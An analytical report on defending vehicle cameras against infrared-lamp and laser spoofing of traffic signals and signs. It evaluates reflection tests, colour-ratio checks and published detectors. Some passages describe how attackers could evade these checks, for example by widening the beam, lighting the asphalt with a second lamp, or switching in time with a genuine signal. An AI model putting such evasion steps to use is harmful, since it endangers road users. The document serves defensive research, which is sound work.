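On a dry, unlit road, a missing patch of reflected light raises the odds that the source is an infrared lamp nearly tenfold. Under street lighting, it raises them by only 5 per cent. Even in the dark, a missing patch loses most of its value as evidence if a genuine lamp there would have a tightly shaped beam, as some signals may have to avoid lighting the ground.

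A visible patch on the dark road is stronger evidence that the lamp is genuine than a missing patch is that it is false. Under these assumptions, a patch appears with 90 per cent of genuine lamps and 2 per cent of infrared ones, making it about 44 times as likely with a genuine lamp. This holds only if the attacker has not added a visible lamp to light the road.

Software that calculates s first could restrict the test to scenes where its result would be informative. It would need the lamp's distance and height, and the prediction is very sensitive to errors in both. If the software underestimates d by a third at a fixed height, the predicted illuminance is more than three times too high, and the software predicts a patch that no genuine lamp would leave.

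### How well driving cameras find faint reflections

The best measurements come from research at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on oncoming headlamps. Its collection of almost 60,000 images is much larger than any available for signals.

Experts could not agree on the outlines of reflections, so *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Ohnemus, Ewecker and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler labelling method. People placed a single point on the brightest spot of each light, and several annotators reviewed the points. The labels distinguish a headlamp in direct view from a reflection or glare, and assign every light to the vehicle that caused it. The collection has 157,835 labelled lights and includes both short-exposure and long-exposure scenes.

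*Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* improved the adaptive threshold that picks out bright areas. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the threshold for each pixel is

T = μ · (1 + κ · (1 − Δ / (1 − Δ)))

where μ is the average brightness in a window around the pixel and Δ is the pixel's difference from that average. After a search for the best settings, the researchers used κ = 0.4 and a window of 19 pixels. In a dark part of the image, Δ is small, so a pixel has to be almost 40 per cent brighter than its surroundings to pass.

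Under street lighting, the signal's patch is only 2.9 per cent brighter than the road, so it fails this requirement. The patch on the unlit road could pass, at least near its edges. A patch wider than the window raises the local average around its middle, so a broad, soft glow is harder to find than a small spot of the same strength.

A small neural network then classified the bright areas by whether they came from an oncoming vehicle. The table shows results for this detector and two sizes of YOLOv5. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that contained a labelled light, and recall is the share of labelled lights that the detector found. The F-score combines the two.

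| Detector | Precision | Recall | F-score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive threshold and small network | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 22 ms |
| YOLOv5, small | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 15 ms |
| YOLOv5, large | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 28 ms |

Even at the highest recall, one light in five goes undetected. The scores also combine headlamps and reflections. Headlamps are much easier to find, so recall for reflections alone is probably lower.

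The reflections still gave useful warning. In 39 test scenes, the detector registered an oncoming car from a single image 2.1 seconds earlier, on average, than the production system. The production system registered no vehicle in 18 of those scenes, so the two averages cover different sets of scenes. Requiring a light to appear in at least five images reduced the advantage to 1.6 seconds, about the same as a human driver's. Five images take 277 milliseconds, but trees and other obstacles can interrupt the sequence. In one scene, the confirmed detection came 2.1 seconds after the first.

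The researchers also installed the system in a car, where it dimmed part of the high beam before an oncoming vehicle appeared. The software located each light by assuming that the road was flat. Its median distance estimate was 12 per cent too far for headlamps and 32 per cent too near for reflections. That was accurate enough to dim part of the beam, but a 32 per cent error in the distance between a signal and the road would make a prediction of illuminance unreliable.

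Ewecker, Ohnemus and colleagues (2022) later tried to separate neighbouring lights more cleanly. In *Combining Visual Saliency Methods and Sparse Keypoint Annotations to Providently Detect Vehicles*, they grew each labelled point outwards into the bright region around it and drew a box around the result. The new boxes were much more likely to contain exactly one light, which helps to match a reflection to its source. But the smaller boxes were harder to learn, and the recall of the large YOLOv5 model fell from 0.76 to 0.58. The detector of Wang and colleagues faces the same trade-off because it has to both find patches and assign them to lamps.

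Rain lowers performance further. *ProvRain* (Varathakumaran and Paramanandham, 2025) tested a detector on rainy night images from the Porsche collection. The detector found 78 per cent of the lights and gave an early warning in 66 per cent of cases. When a second network first removed the rain streaks, both figures rose to about 89 per cent, but the speed fell from 20 to 14 images per second. The second network had to be trained on rainy night images, because a general-purpose denoiser sometimes added streaks that hid real lights.

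### From headlamps to traffic signals

A headlamp that sends 10,000 candela towards a guardrail 30 metres away, at an angle of incidence of 70 degrees, produces 3.8 lux on the guardrail. The signal in the example produces 0.057 lux on the road, about 67 times less. The recall measured with headlamps is therefore more likely to be an upper limit on the recall for signals than an estimate of it.

Most signals are also in towns, where other lights make their reflections harder to see. Ewecker and colleagues report that human drivers noticed oncoming cars 1.3 seconds before the cars came into view on rural roads, but only 0.3 seconds before in towns. Buildings and shorter sight lines may explain part of the difference.

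A separate collection now covers urban streets. Dataset Ninja's *PVDN Urban Dataset* describes it as 14,688 images from 140 night scenes in two German cities. Its labels mark the area of 33,545 reflections, from oncoming vehicles only. The average reflection covers 0.12 per cent of the image, or about 2,500 pixels, though some are only a few pixels wide. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night in Urban Scenarios* (Ewecker, 2025) used urban images to evaluate networks that classify every pixel, and found them promising but too prone to false detections.

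If a system that detects oncoming cars mistakes a shop window's glow for a reflection, it may dim the headlamps unnecessarily. A reflection test that makes the same mistake may attribute the glow to an infrared lamp and accept the lamp as genuine.

Signals do have some advantages. The lamp is already in view, so the software can predict roughly where its light should fall and what colour it should have. The Porsche detectors had to search the whole image for light from a source that was not yet in view. A signal lamp also does not move, and a stationary car can collect many images of the same patch.

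### Matching by timing

When a signal changes, the software can separate its reflection from the uneven asphalt by subtracting an image taken before the change from one taken after it. Stains, repairs and the steady light of street lamps cancel out, leaving only what changed and random noise. Collecting more images of an unchanging lamp does not separate its reflection from the stains, because both stay in place.

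On the same street-lit road, a camera in a stationary car can compare images from before and after a red lamp switches on. Subtracting one image from another raises the noise in each pixel from 7 to about 10 electrons, so the lamp's 1.3 electrons per pixel give a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.7 over 800 pixels. Averaging ten images before the change and ten after it raises the ratio to about 12. At 30 images per second, each set takes a third of a second. With the same 10 per cent allowance for blocked or misplaced patches, the likelihood ratio of a missing patch rises from 1.05 to 9.8, the same as on the unlit road.

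Detecting the reflection in daylight remains impractical. At the same image rate, the camera would need more than two hours of images on each side of the change to raise the ratio to 3, and the sunlight would have to stay constant throughout.

A lamp and its reflection should change almost together. The Institute of Transportation Engineers requires an LED pedestrian signal to take no more than 75 milliseconds either to reach 90 per cent of its full light or to go dark. If vehicle signals switch as quickly, a camera taking 30 images per second should record the whole change within about three images. The reflection should also follow the signal's colours in order, from green to yellow to red.

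A single match may be a coincidence, but repeated matches are less likely to be. If passing headlamps and other causes change the brightness of the patch once every five seconds on average, the chance of a change within any particular 0.15 seconds is about 3 per cent. Three matches in a row would then happen by chance about 27 times in a million, if the changes are independent.

Lamps that share a controller do not switch independently. Two signals facing the same approach switch together, so timing cannot show which of them lit the road. An attacker could exploit this by switching an infrared lamp in time with a genuine signal beside it. Brake lamps cause a similar problem when drivers react to the signal, although the lamps usually come on a little later.

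The subtraction is harder when the car is moving. At 50 km/h the car travels 4.6 metres in a third of a second, so the software has to align the images with the road before comparing them. The car's own headlamp beam also moves, so the subtraction doesn't remove it. The method therefore suits a car waiting at a junction better than one approaching it, although a quick decision matters more on the approach. It also works only when the lamp's light changes, so an attacker can evade it by leaving the false lamp on.

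## Whether infrared light really fails to reflect

The 2021 detector depends on the claim that roads and walls absorb near-infrared light more strongly than visible light, and the likelihood ratios for dry roads were calculated on the assumption that this is true. The claim can be checked against published reflectance measurements and camera images.

### The evidence for the claim

Wang and colleagues support the claim with their photographs of a white wall and a green wall, and with two citations. One is a document by the instrument maker PerkinElmer on reflection measurements. The other is *Absorption and attenuation of visible and near-infrared light in water* (1997), in which Pegau, Gray and Zaneveld measured how strongly pure and salt water absorb light at 15 wavelengths. Wang and colleagues quote no reflectance value from either source.

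Water absorbs near infrared more strongly than visible light. After a metre of clear water, about 70 per cent of light at 650 nanometres remains, but only 1 or 2 per cent of light at 850. The film of water on a wet road, however, is perhaps a millimetre thick, and infrared light loses less than 1 per cent in crossing it twice. The reflectance of the road itself depends on its minerals and binder and on how they scatter light, so it cannot be inferred from measurements of water.

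Other passages in the 2021 paper count against the claim. Its background section describes security cameras and night-vision devices that make images from reflected infrared. The paper also argues against infrared-cut filters because moonlight, vehicle lamps and halogen lamps emit infrared, which helps an unfiltered camera at night. That light helps mainly because the scene reflects it into the lens.

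The detector also avoids cars because their paint, which is often acrylic, reflects infrared. But wall paint often has an acrylic binder too, and white wall paint usually gets its colour from titanium dioxide, a pigment that strongly scatters near infrared. A white wall is therefore unlikely to absorb near infrared.

### Measured reflectance

In *Reflective Properties of Asphalt and Concrete Surfaces*, Staenz and Itten measured the reflectance of eight kinds of asphalt and concrete outdoors. Their instrument used the same broad wavelength bands as the early Landsat satellites, so the figures are averages over each band. The paint and foliage values in the table are typical, and actual values vary with pigment, plant and wear.

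| Surface | Visible or red light | Near infrared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 5–11% | 6–13% | Staenz and Itten |
| Concrete | 9–35% | 12–40% | Staenz and Itten |
| White road or car paint | Well over 50% | Well over 50% | Typical |
| Black car paint with carbon pigment | About 5% | About 5% | Typical |
| Green foliage | About 5% | About 45% | Typical |

The ranges for asphalt and concrete are slightly higher in the near infrared, the opposite of what the detector needs. The detailed results, printed in *Actes du Symposium International de la Commission VII*, give somewhat different upper limits of 40 per cent in the red band and 35 per cent in the near infrared. The brightest concrete may therefore reflect a little less infrared than red, but the difference is far too small to make a patch of light disappear.

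Measurements at finer wavelength steps agree. Herold and Roberts (2005), in *Spectral characteristics of asphalt road aging and deterioration*, held a spectrometer one metre above roads near Goleta, California, and compared the reflected sunlight with that from a white standard. New asphalt reflected least near 350 nanometres and steadily more at longer wavelengths, because the hydrocarbons in the binder absorb less there. In aerial images, newly paved roads reflected 2 to 4 percentage points more at 830 nanometres than at 490. If reflectance rises at an even rate, a road that reflects 6 per cent at 650 nanometres reflects about 7 or 8 per cent at 850.

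Asphalt gets brighter with age as the binder wears away and exposes the stone. Reflectance increases at every wavelength, and most in the infrared, where Herold and Roberts found gains of more than 10 percentage points. Iron oxides in the stone cause shallow dips near 670 and 870 nanometres, close to the wavelengths of both red signals and infrared lamps. Cracks darken the surface, and a slurry used to fill them reflected about 5 per cent of light across the spectrum. None of the road surfaces they describe turns dark in the near infrared.

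Wang and colleagues are right that a surface may absorb most of the infrared that reaches it. In *Investigation on Mixed Reflection Behavior of Cool Pavement Coating*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that black asphalt reflects 5 to 10 per cent of sunlight between 295 and 2,500 nanometres. But such asphalt also absorbs most of the red light. The detector needs a large difference between red and infrared reflectance, and the measurements show almost none.

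No single rule about infrared reflection would hold for all materials. *HSI-Road Relabeled* (2026), which adds surface-type labels to a collection of road images, notes that near infrared can help distinguish surfaces that look alike in colour images. The reflection from car paint also depends on angle. *Calibrated Vehicle Paint Signatures for Simulating Hyperspectral Imagery* (2020) compared airborne and ground measurements of a white car, and suggested that they differed partly because paint does not scatter light evenly in all directions. Developers could look up individual materials in NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS Spectral Library* (2018), which contains more than 3,400 spectra.

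Foliage might provide a better test than asphalt. The two reflect similar shares of red light, but leaves reflect about six times as much infrared light as asphalt does. Unusually bright leaves beside a supposedly red signal would therefore be a reason for suspicion. The 2021 detector does not use this difference.

### Infrared reflections in camera images

Two later experiments recorded infrared reflections directly. Sato and colleagues measured the lowest laser power that an automotive camera without a filter could detect. They placed a 780-nanometre laser three metres from an aluminium sign, lit the room to 100 lux and spread the beam into a spot 15 centimetres across. The spot appeared in the image at 2.4 milliwatts, which is less than a laser pointer emits.

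The attack also worked with lasers at 830 and 980 nanometres, so the result is not specific to 780. When the researchers moved the camera 1.5 metres sideways, away from the laser, the spot's effect on the pixel values fell by at most 18 per cent, so the sign was scattering infrared over a wide range of angles. Yet when Sato and colleagues describe the 2021 defence, they repeat without objection the claim that infrared light does not reflect off roads.

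Kühr and colleagues made the other observation. They photographed their spinning bar of 860-nanometre LEDs with the same type of image sensor, with and without an infrared-cut filter. The filter removed the LEDs from the image and also darkened the rest of the scene. The researchers attribute the darkening to the loss of infrared reflections. Automatic exposure is an unlikely cause because, if it was on, it would have tended to brighten the filtered image.

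Neither experiment used a road as the reflecting surface. Sato and colleagues concentrated laser light on a metal sign, and Kühr and colleagues published a pair of photographs without measuring the reflections. The experiments do show that cameras can record infrared reflected from ordinary objects, and the spectrometer measurements give no reason to think asphalt is an exception.

### Why the walls stayed dark

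The walls in the 2021 photographs still showed no infrared patch. Possible causes include bright room light, a badly aimed or widely spread beam, a sensor that responds weakly at 850 nanometres, and an infrared-cut filter. A rough calculation shows how much each could contribute.

Suppose a 3-watt LED emits 1 watt of infrared and spreads it evenly over one square metre of wall. That power per unit area is about seven times the level at which Sato and colleagues' camera first recorded a spot. The wall receives 4.3 million infrared photons per square micrometre per second. A red pixel in the earlier example is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 times as sensitive at 850 nanometres as at 630, so these photons have the same effect on it as 1.6 million red ones. Room light of 300 lux supplies about 0.84 million photons in the red band to the same area each second. If the wall reflects infrared and red light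 equally well, the lamp increases the wall's red value by 190 per cent, which would be obvious in a photograph.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Increase in the wall's red value |
|---|---|
| None | 190% |
| Sensor only a third as sensitive at 850 nm | 64% |
| Room light of 3,000 lux | 19% |
| Beam spread over 10 square metres | 19% |
| Wall reflects infrared a tenth as well as red | 19% |
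| Filter that passes 1% of the infrared | 1.9% |

An increase of 19 per cent should still be visible, but one of 1.9 per cent would probably go unnoticed. For absorption alone to reduce the increase to 1.9 per cent, the wall would have to reflect infrared a hundredth as well as red light. A white wall that reflects 80 per cent of red light would then reflect only 0.8 per cent of infrared, far less than black asphalt does.

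The paper's description fits some of the other causes better than others:

- **Room light.** The walls showed their own colours under the infrared lamp, so visible light was present. The paper does not give its level, and 3,000 lux would be unusually bright for a room.
- **Beam.** The lamps were aimed at the wall. A narrow beam would therefore have made a smaller and brighter patch, unless it missed the part in the photograph. A very wide beam would have made a fainter one.
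- **Sensitivity.** The same Sony IMX689 sensor recorded 850-nanometre LEDs seen directly, and that wavelength lies near the usual infrared peak of colour sensors. Weak sensitivity is thus a poor explanation on its own.
- **Filter.** The IMX689 is a mobile-phone sensor, and phone cameras normally have an infrared-cut filter. The direct images of LEDs do not rule one out, since a bright lamp can show through it.

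The most likely explanation is a filter combined with ordinary room light, though a very wide beam in a very bright room would also reduce the increase to 1.9 per cent. Every plausible explanation involves the lamp, the room or the camera, and none requires walls that absorb infrared unusually well.

### When an infrared lamp would leave no patch

The same reasoning applies to the road. Suppose the infrared lamp that deceived the Tesla, which has 30 watts of LEDs, emits 10 watts of infrared in a wide beam from the usual height of a signal, 5 metres. It sends about 3.1 watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle) towards a point on the road 20 metres ahead. The road there receives 3.1 × 5 / 20.6³ = 0.0018 watts per square metre, or about 7,600 photons per square micrometre per second. After the correction for sensitivity, these count as 2,850 red photons, compared with about 800 from the genuine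 signal in the earlier calculation.

Even if asphalt reflects infrared no better than red, a camera without a filter would therefore record a patch from the infrared lamp 3.6 times as strong as the genuine signal's. The detector could then accept the lamp as genuine.

A narrow beam that mostly misses the road changes the result. The table gives the likelihood ratio of a missing patch again for the dry, unlit road, where it was 9.8 when we assumed that infrared adds nothing.

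| Infrared lamp and camera | Patch, relative to a genuine signal's | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wide beam, no filter | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Beam with 1% of that intensity towards the road, no filter | 0.036 | 9.5 |
| Wide beam, filter that passes 1% | 0.036 | 9.5 |

A missing patch of reflected light can therefore still indicate an infrared lamp, but only when the lamp's beam misses the road or the camera suppresses infrared. Attackers can save power by concentrating the beam on the car, but those who know about the reflection test can widen the beam or aim a second infrared lamp at the asphalt. An infrared filter fitted by the carmaker makes the test more reliable, but cameras with the filter also need the test least, because the filter makes infrared lamps a hundred times weaker in the image.

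This might also explain part of the detector's published AUC of 0.82. If the researchers' infrared lamps had narrow beams, or their camera had a filter, the detector could have separated many of those lamps from visible ones even though the general claim about materials is wrong. In that case, it could perform much worse with another camera or against a lamp with a wider beam.

### An experiment to settle the question

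A white reference panel known to reflect infrared well, placed beside the wall, would have made the 2021 experiment much more informative. If the panel had also stayed dark, the cause would have been the lamp or the camera. If only the panel had lit up, the wall would have been absorbing the infrared.

The panel also makes it possible to measure reflectance with an ordinary camera. The experimenter places it next to a sample of asphalt, lights both evenly with one lamp, and takes an image with the lamp on and another with it off. The sample's reflectance at the lamp's wavelength is

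ρ_sample = ρ_panel · (S_on − S_off) / (P_on − P_off)

where S and P are the average pixel values of the sample and the panel. Subtracting the image with the lamp off removes the room light. The power of the lamp and the sensitivity of the camera affect the sample and the panel equally, so they cancel out. The method requires raw images, a fixed exposure and pixels well below saturation, because ordinary image processing would distort the ratio.

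The experimenter would repeat this with narrow-band lamps at 650, 780, 850 and 940 nanometres on new and worn asphalt, concrete and the two painted walls, each dry and wet. If the claim is right, reflectance will be far lower at 850 nanometres than at 650. The published measurements suggest that for dry asphalt the two will be nearly equal, with reflectance slightly higher at 850.

A trial on a dark road would then test the beam and the filter. The experimenter would place an infrared lamp and a red signal at the same height and record each with a wide and a narrow beam, using a camera with a removable filter. Measuring the light that reaches the asphalt with a radiometer would help show whether a missing patch in the images came from too little light on the road or too little response in the camera.

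## Checking a light's colour against its expected spectrum

The colour test measures the lamp's own light, so it needs no lit patch of road and does not depend on how asphalt reflects infrared. However, the software needs data on which colours a genuine lamp may have and what channel values those colours produce on the vehicle's camera.

### The legal limits

Colour standards describe light by two numbers, x and y. They come from three weighted sums of the lamp's spectrum, called X, Y and Z. The weights represent the colour vision of a standard observer that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1931. Then

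x = X / (X + Y + Z)

y = Y / (X + Y + Z)

Dividing by the total removes brightness and leaves only colour. A typical red LED has x of about 0.70 and y of about 0.30.

UN Regulation No. 48 governs lamps on vehicles in Europe and many other countries. In the text that the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) printed, red light must satisfy

y ≤ 0.335 and y ≥ 0.980 − x

The first condition excludes orange, and the second excludes purple and pale pink. The remaining edges of the red region are the limits of physically possible colour. Amber and white have their own regions. The last column lists the single wavelengths that fall within each region, calculated from the regulation's corner points.

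| Colour | Corner points (x, y) | Single wavelengths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.645, 0.335), (0.665, 0.335), (0.735, 0.265), (0.721, 0.259) | About 610 nm and longer |
| Amber | (0.545, 0.425), (0.560, 0.440), (0.609, 0.390), (0.597, 0.390) | About 587 to 596 nm |
| White | (0.310, 0.348), (0.453, 0.440), (0.500, 0.440), (0.500, 0.382), (0.443, 0.382), (0.310, 0.283) | None |

Traffic signals have separate standards. DIN's *Traffic control equipment* (2024), the German edition of the European standard EN 12368, covers red, yellow and green signals 200 or 300 millimetres across. CIE's *Colours of light signals* (2001) covers signal lights on roads, railways, ships and aircraft.

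These limits apply to the lamp as a whole. The American standard J578 (SAE, 2006) covers the overall colour of the light in a given direction, not the colour of a small area of the lens. A camera close to a lamp can resolve these areas, so software should average over as much of the lamp as it can.

The limits also don't restrict infrared, because the standard observer's weights are practically zero beyond 780 nanometres. A lamp may emit any amount of near infrared and still be legally red.

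### From a spectrum to channel ratios

The image-formation formula gives the channel values that a camera should record for a known spectrum. The next table applies it to a red LED that peaks at 630 nanometres. The sensitivities are assumed for a camera without an infrared-cut filter and extend the ones used earlier for 630 and 850 nanometres.

| Wavelength | LED output | Red sensitivity | Green sensitivity | Blue sensitivity |
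|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 nm | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 620 nm | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 630 nm | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 640 nm | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 650 nm | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Sum of output × sensitivity** | | **1.69** | **0.22** | **0.11** |

The green-to-red ratio is 0.22 / 1.69 = 0.13 and the blue-to-red ratio is 0.11 / 1.69 = 0.06.

Repeating the calculation at the edges of the legal region gives the range of ratios that a genuine red lamp may have. Pure light at 610 nanometres, the orange edge, gives a green-to-red ratio of 0.20 and a blue-to-red ratio of 0.06. Pure light at 650 nanometres gives 0.11 and 0.07. The condition y ≥ 0.980 − x also lets white light make up about 6 per cent of a red lamp's lumens, which raises the ratios at 610 nanometres to 0.23 and 0.08. For ordinary red lamps with little infrared, the permitted region on this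 camera runs from about 0.10 to 0.23 in green-to-red and from 0.06 to 0.08 in blue-to-red.

A practical test needs a margin for noise and for differences between cameras of the same model. An LED's peak wavelength shifts with temperature by roughly a tenth of a nanometre per degree, and manufacturers may specify a range of tens of nanometres for one product. These variations matter little here because the ratios change slowly between 620 and 660 nanometres. The software could, for example, accept any lamp with a green-to-red ratio below 0.30 and a blue-to-red ratio below 0.15.

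| Light | Green / red | Blue / red | Accepted as red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red LED, 630 nm | 0.13 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 610 nm with the permitted white | 0.23 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Amber LED, 590 nm | 0.58 | 0.08 | No |
| Infrared LED, 780 nm | 0.64 | 0.57 | No |
| Infrared LED, 850 nm | 0.93 | 0.93 | No |
| Red tail lamp with a filament bulb | 0.56 | 0.50 | No |

At 850 nanometres the dyes in the colour filters are almost transparent, so the three channels respond nearly equally. Without further processing, the infrared lamp would look grey or white. Its magenta colour comes mostly from white balance, which raises the lamp's red and blue values above its green value.

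The software therefore has to test the values from before white balance, or adjust its limits. It also has to allow for the tone curve, which brightens dark values for display. White balance halves the red LED's green-to-red ratio from 0.13 to 0.065, and a standard tone curve then raises it to 0.29. The same steps change the 850-nanometre lamp's ratio from 0.93 to 0.47 and then to 0.71. The two lamps can still be told apart, but limits calculated for raw values would be wrong for the finished image.

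### Why a genuine tail lamp can fail

The filament bulb in the last row of the table is a serious problem for the test. A filament at 2,800 kelvin emits about 2.5 times as many photons per nanometre at 850 nanometres as at 630. The red plastic over the bulb blocks green and blue light but usually lets near infrared through. The red lamp looks ordinary to people and meets the legal limits, but a camera without an infrared-cut filter records a large share of infrared along with the red.

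The ratios of 0.56 and 0.50 come from adding up the filament's output from 600 to 1,000 nanometres, weighted by the assumed sensitivities. The software could accept such lamps if its limits were raised to 0.65 and 0.60. It would still reject the infrared lamp at 850 nanometres, but it would accept the one at 780, which is within the range attackers have used. Applying the stricter limits only to traffic signals would help where all signals are known to use LEDs. For tail lamps, the software would have to either accept both old bulbs and some infrared lamps or reject both.

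### Measuring the rim

A saturated pixel no longer records the correct green-to-red ratio. The next table shows how the recorded light changes with distance from the centre of each lamp. It starts from the white-balanced values in the first example and leaves out the tone curve. The correct green-to-red ratios are 0.06 and 0.47.

| Relative light | Red signal (R, G, B) | Green / red | Infrared lamp (R, G, B) | Green / red |
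|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (centre) | 255, 255, 255 | 1.00 | 255, 255, 255 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 255, 100, 80 | 0.39 | 255, 255, 255 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 255, 30, 24 | 0.12 | 255, 210, 255 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 160, 10, 8 | 0.06 | 150, 70, 112 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 (outer rim) | 48, 3, 2 | 0.06 | 45, 21, 34 | 0.47 |

The lamps look identical at the centre. Where only the red channel has reached its maximum, the ratio is still wrong and makes the genuine signal look less red than it is. Only the two outer rows give correct ratios, so the software should use pixels in which every channel is below its maximum, perhaps below 240, and red is well above the noise. It should also subtract the background, because the rim includes light from whatever is behind the lamp. A bright sky or a street-lit wall would add green and blue light, pushing a genuine signal out of the permitted region.

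The rim is narrow because the whole lamp covers few pixels. In the image used for the reflection calculations, a 300-millimetre signal is about 8 pixels across at 50 metres and 4 at 100 metres. The processor also has to estimate two of each pixel's three colours from neighbouring pixels, and this estimate is least reliable at a sharp edge, where the colour test has to measure. A second image taken with one-fortieth of the exposure time would reduce the values at the centre of the lamp in this example to those in the fourth row, and the software could then average over the whole lamp.

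### Counting near-maximum pixels around a bright core

Kühr and colleagues built a detector that uses the clipped pixels instead of avoiding them. They designed it for their spinning bar of infrared LEDs, which they recorded with a Sony IMX708 sensor that had no infrared-cut filter.

The software first marks every pixel in which all three channels are at or close to 255. It joins neighbouring marked pixels into regions and ignores regions below a minimum size. It then draws a somewhat larger box around each remaining region. For each channel, it counts the pixels in the box that have one of the five highest values, normally 251 to 255. If the red and blue counts both exceed the green count, the software reports an infrared display.

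The saturated core adds equally to all three counts, so any difference comes from the rim. In the table above, the infrared lamp at a relative light of 3 has red, green and blue values of 255, 210 and 255. Such pixels add to the red and blue counts but not the green, so the software raises an alarm. Around the genuine signal, red saturates far from the centre, green much closer in, and blue closest. The red count is therefore high, but the blue count is no higher than the green, so there is no alarm. A white lamp with correct white balance produces three roughly equal counts.

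Kühr and colleagues tested the detector on more than 180,000 images, of which about 27,000 showed no attack.

| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign by day | 79.25% | 0.03% |
| 30 km/h sign by day | 78.39% | 0% |
| 30 km/h sign, 10 cm display | 66.26% | 0% |
| 30 km/h sign, 20 cm display | 55.45% | 0% |
| Portable 15 cm display | 98.30% | 0% |
| Stop sign at night | 98.89% | 0% |
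| 30 km/h sign at night | 89.08% | 0% |
| Display in a different position | 68.51% | No unattacked images |

Detection did not consistently get worse as displays got smaller, although the researchers describe the detector as less successful with smaller displays. The 15-centimetre display was among the easiest to detect and the 20-centimetre one was the hardest. The detector did better at night than by day with both signs, probably because the camera's longer exposure produced more glare and so a wider rim. If the LEDs do not saturate all three colour channels anywhere, the software has no region to examine and misses the attack.

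There were two false alarms, both in the daytime stop-sign test. If the 27,000 unattacked images were independent, the false positive rate would be 0.007 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) from 0.001 to 0.03 per cent. But the images come from video, where successive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent. At 30 images per second, 27,000 images amount to 15 minutes of video, or thirty of the half-minute clips the researchers used. If both false alarms occurred in one clip, the rate per clip is 1 in 30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 17 per cent.

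The same caution applies to the true positive rates. If every image counted as a separate measurement, the sampling error within a test would be tiny, yet the rates differ between tests by more than 40 percentage points. Treating each of the eight tests as one measurement gives an average of 79 per cent, with an interval from 66 to 92 per cent.

The unattacked images also seem to have been easy. They showed the same signs with the LEDs switched off, and the software can raise an alarm only where it finds a saturated region. The paper does not report how many of these images contained one. Some of the bright lamps on a city street at night could trigger the detector, because many lenses leave a purple fringe around very bright lights. A filament tail lamp could also trigger it. On the assumed camera, white balance would turn the lamp's ratios into relative values of 100 for red, 28 for green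 and 40 for blue, so blue would reach its maximum farther out than green, as it does with an infrared lamp. The detector requires no minimum difference between the counts, so a single extra pixel in red and in blue is enough for an alarm.

### Combining colour with laser speckle

Sato and colleagues looked for infrared on a sign's surface instead of in a lamp. Their attack used a laser, and when laser light hits a rough surface, the camera records speckle, a random pattern of fine bright and dark grains that other light doesn't produce. Speckle forms because the laser's waves are in step, so the waves scattered from neighbouring bumps reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others.

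The detector starts with the box that sign-recognition software has drawn around a sign. A colour mask keeps only the pixels whose colour lies within the range the researchers measured for infrared on that camera. The software then smooths the image to separate fine detail from broad areas of colour, and keeps the fine detail. If more than 1 per cent of the selected region varies strongly between neighbouring pixels, the software reports an attack. It needs the mask because lettering and edges on an ordinary sign also contain fine detail.

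The table gives the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals. All the images came from an automotive OnSemi camera.

| Conditions | True positive rate | Interval | False positive rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 75 (96%) | 89–99% | 2 of 75 (2.7%) | 0.3–9% |
| Night | 69 of 75 (92%) | 83–97% | 5 of 75 (6.7%) | 2–15% |
| Both together | 141 of 150 (94%) | 89–97% | 7 of 150 (4.7%) | 2–9% |

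The day and night intervals overlap so much that the test does not establish a difference between the two conditions. The combined rates of 94 and 4.7 per cent summarise the results better than the mix of day and night figures in the paper's abstract.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers, who call the work a proof of concept, drew the images at random from their own outdoor trials, so many may show the same sign and laser spot. They also measured the colour ranges in outdoor experiments with the same camera, and they do not describe a separate set of images for choosing the 1 per cent threshold.

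The results also do not show how much the colour mask contributed, because the researchers did not test it without the search for speckle. It may have contributed little by day, when the infrared spot looked orange, as do many harmless things, including roadworks signs and sunlit rust. The search for speckle also has limits. With an f/1.6 lens, speckle grains from a 780-nanometre laser are about 1.2 micrometres across on the sensor, so a 3-micrometre pixel averages about six of them and the contrast falls to roughly 40 per cent. Movement during the exposure blurs the pattern further, and the trials with a moving car went no faster than 13 km/h. An infrared LED produces almost no speckle, so the detector would probably miss the infrared torch that Zimmer and colleagues used.

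### One laser, two colours

The colour ranges from the OnSemi camera show how unstable false colour is. Sato and colleagues give them as the codes that web designers use, which convert to these values:

| Outdoor light | Range of red, green, blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 255, 178, 102 to 204, 102, 0 | Orange |
| Dim | 207, 159, 255 to 218, 112, 214 | Purple |

The laser spot's blue-to-red ratio is between 0 and 0.4 in bright light and between 1.0 and 1.2 in dim light, even though the laser's wavelength is the same. A detector that uses a fixed rule that infrared looks magenta would therefore miss the spot by day.

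White balance probably explains part of the change. Under daylight a camera amplifies red more than blue, and under yellowish street lamps it does the reverse. But white balance multiplies each channel, which cannot reduce the blue value to zero, so some later processing probably contributed too, such as a colour correction that subtracts part of one channel from another. Sunlight reflected from the sign also mixes with the laser light. The "bright" trials averaged 982 lux, about 2 per cent of full daylight, so the colour could change again in strong sun.

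The colour also changes from one camera to another. Sato and colleagues ran their attack on four camera models, and the spot had a different colour on each. They used a simulation to predict which wrong sign the recognition software would report, but its predictions for the speed-limit sign on a Raspberry Pi camera were never right. They attribute this to the colour of the spot, which depends on the sensor. Kühr and colleagues state that their red-and-blue pattern is also specific to the sensor and has to be derived from its spectral response. A carmaker would therefore need to measure the sensitivities of each camera model, and repeat the measurement after a change of sensor, lens or filter.

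Calculating the expected ratios from raw values avoids much of this trouble, because the processor applies white balance and colour correction later. Both research groups instead worked on finished images, whose colours the processor had already adjusted to the scene.

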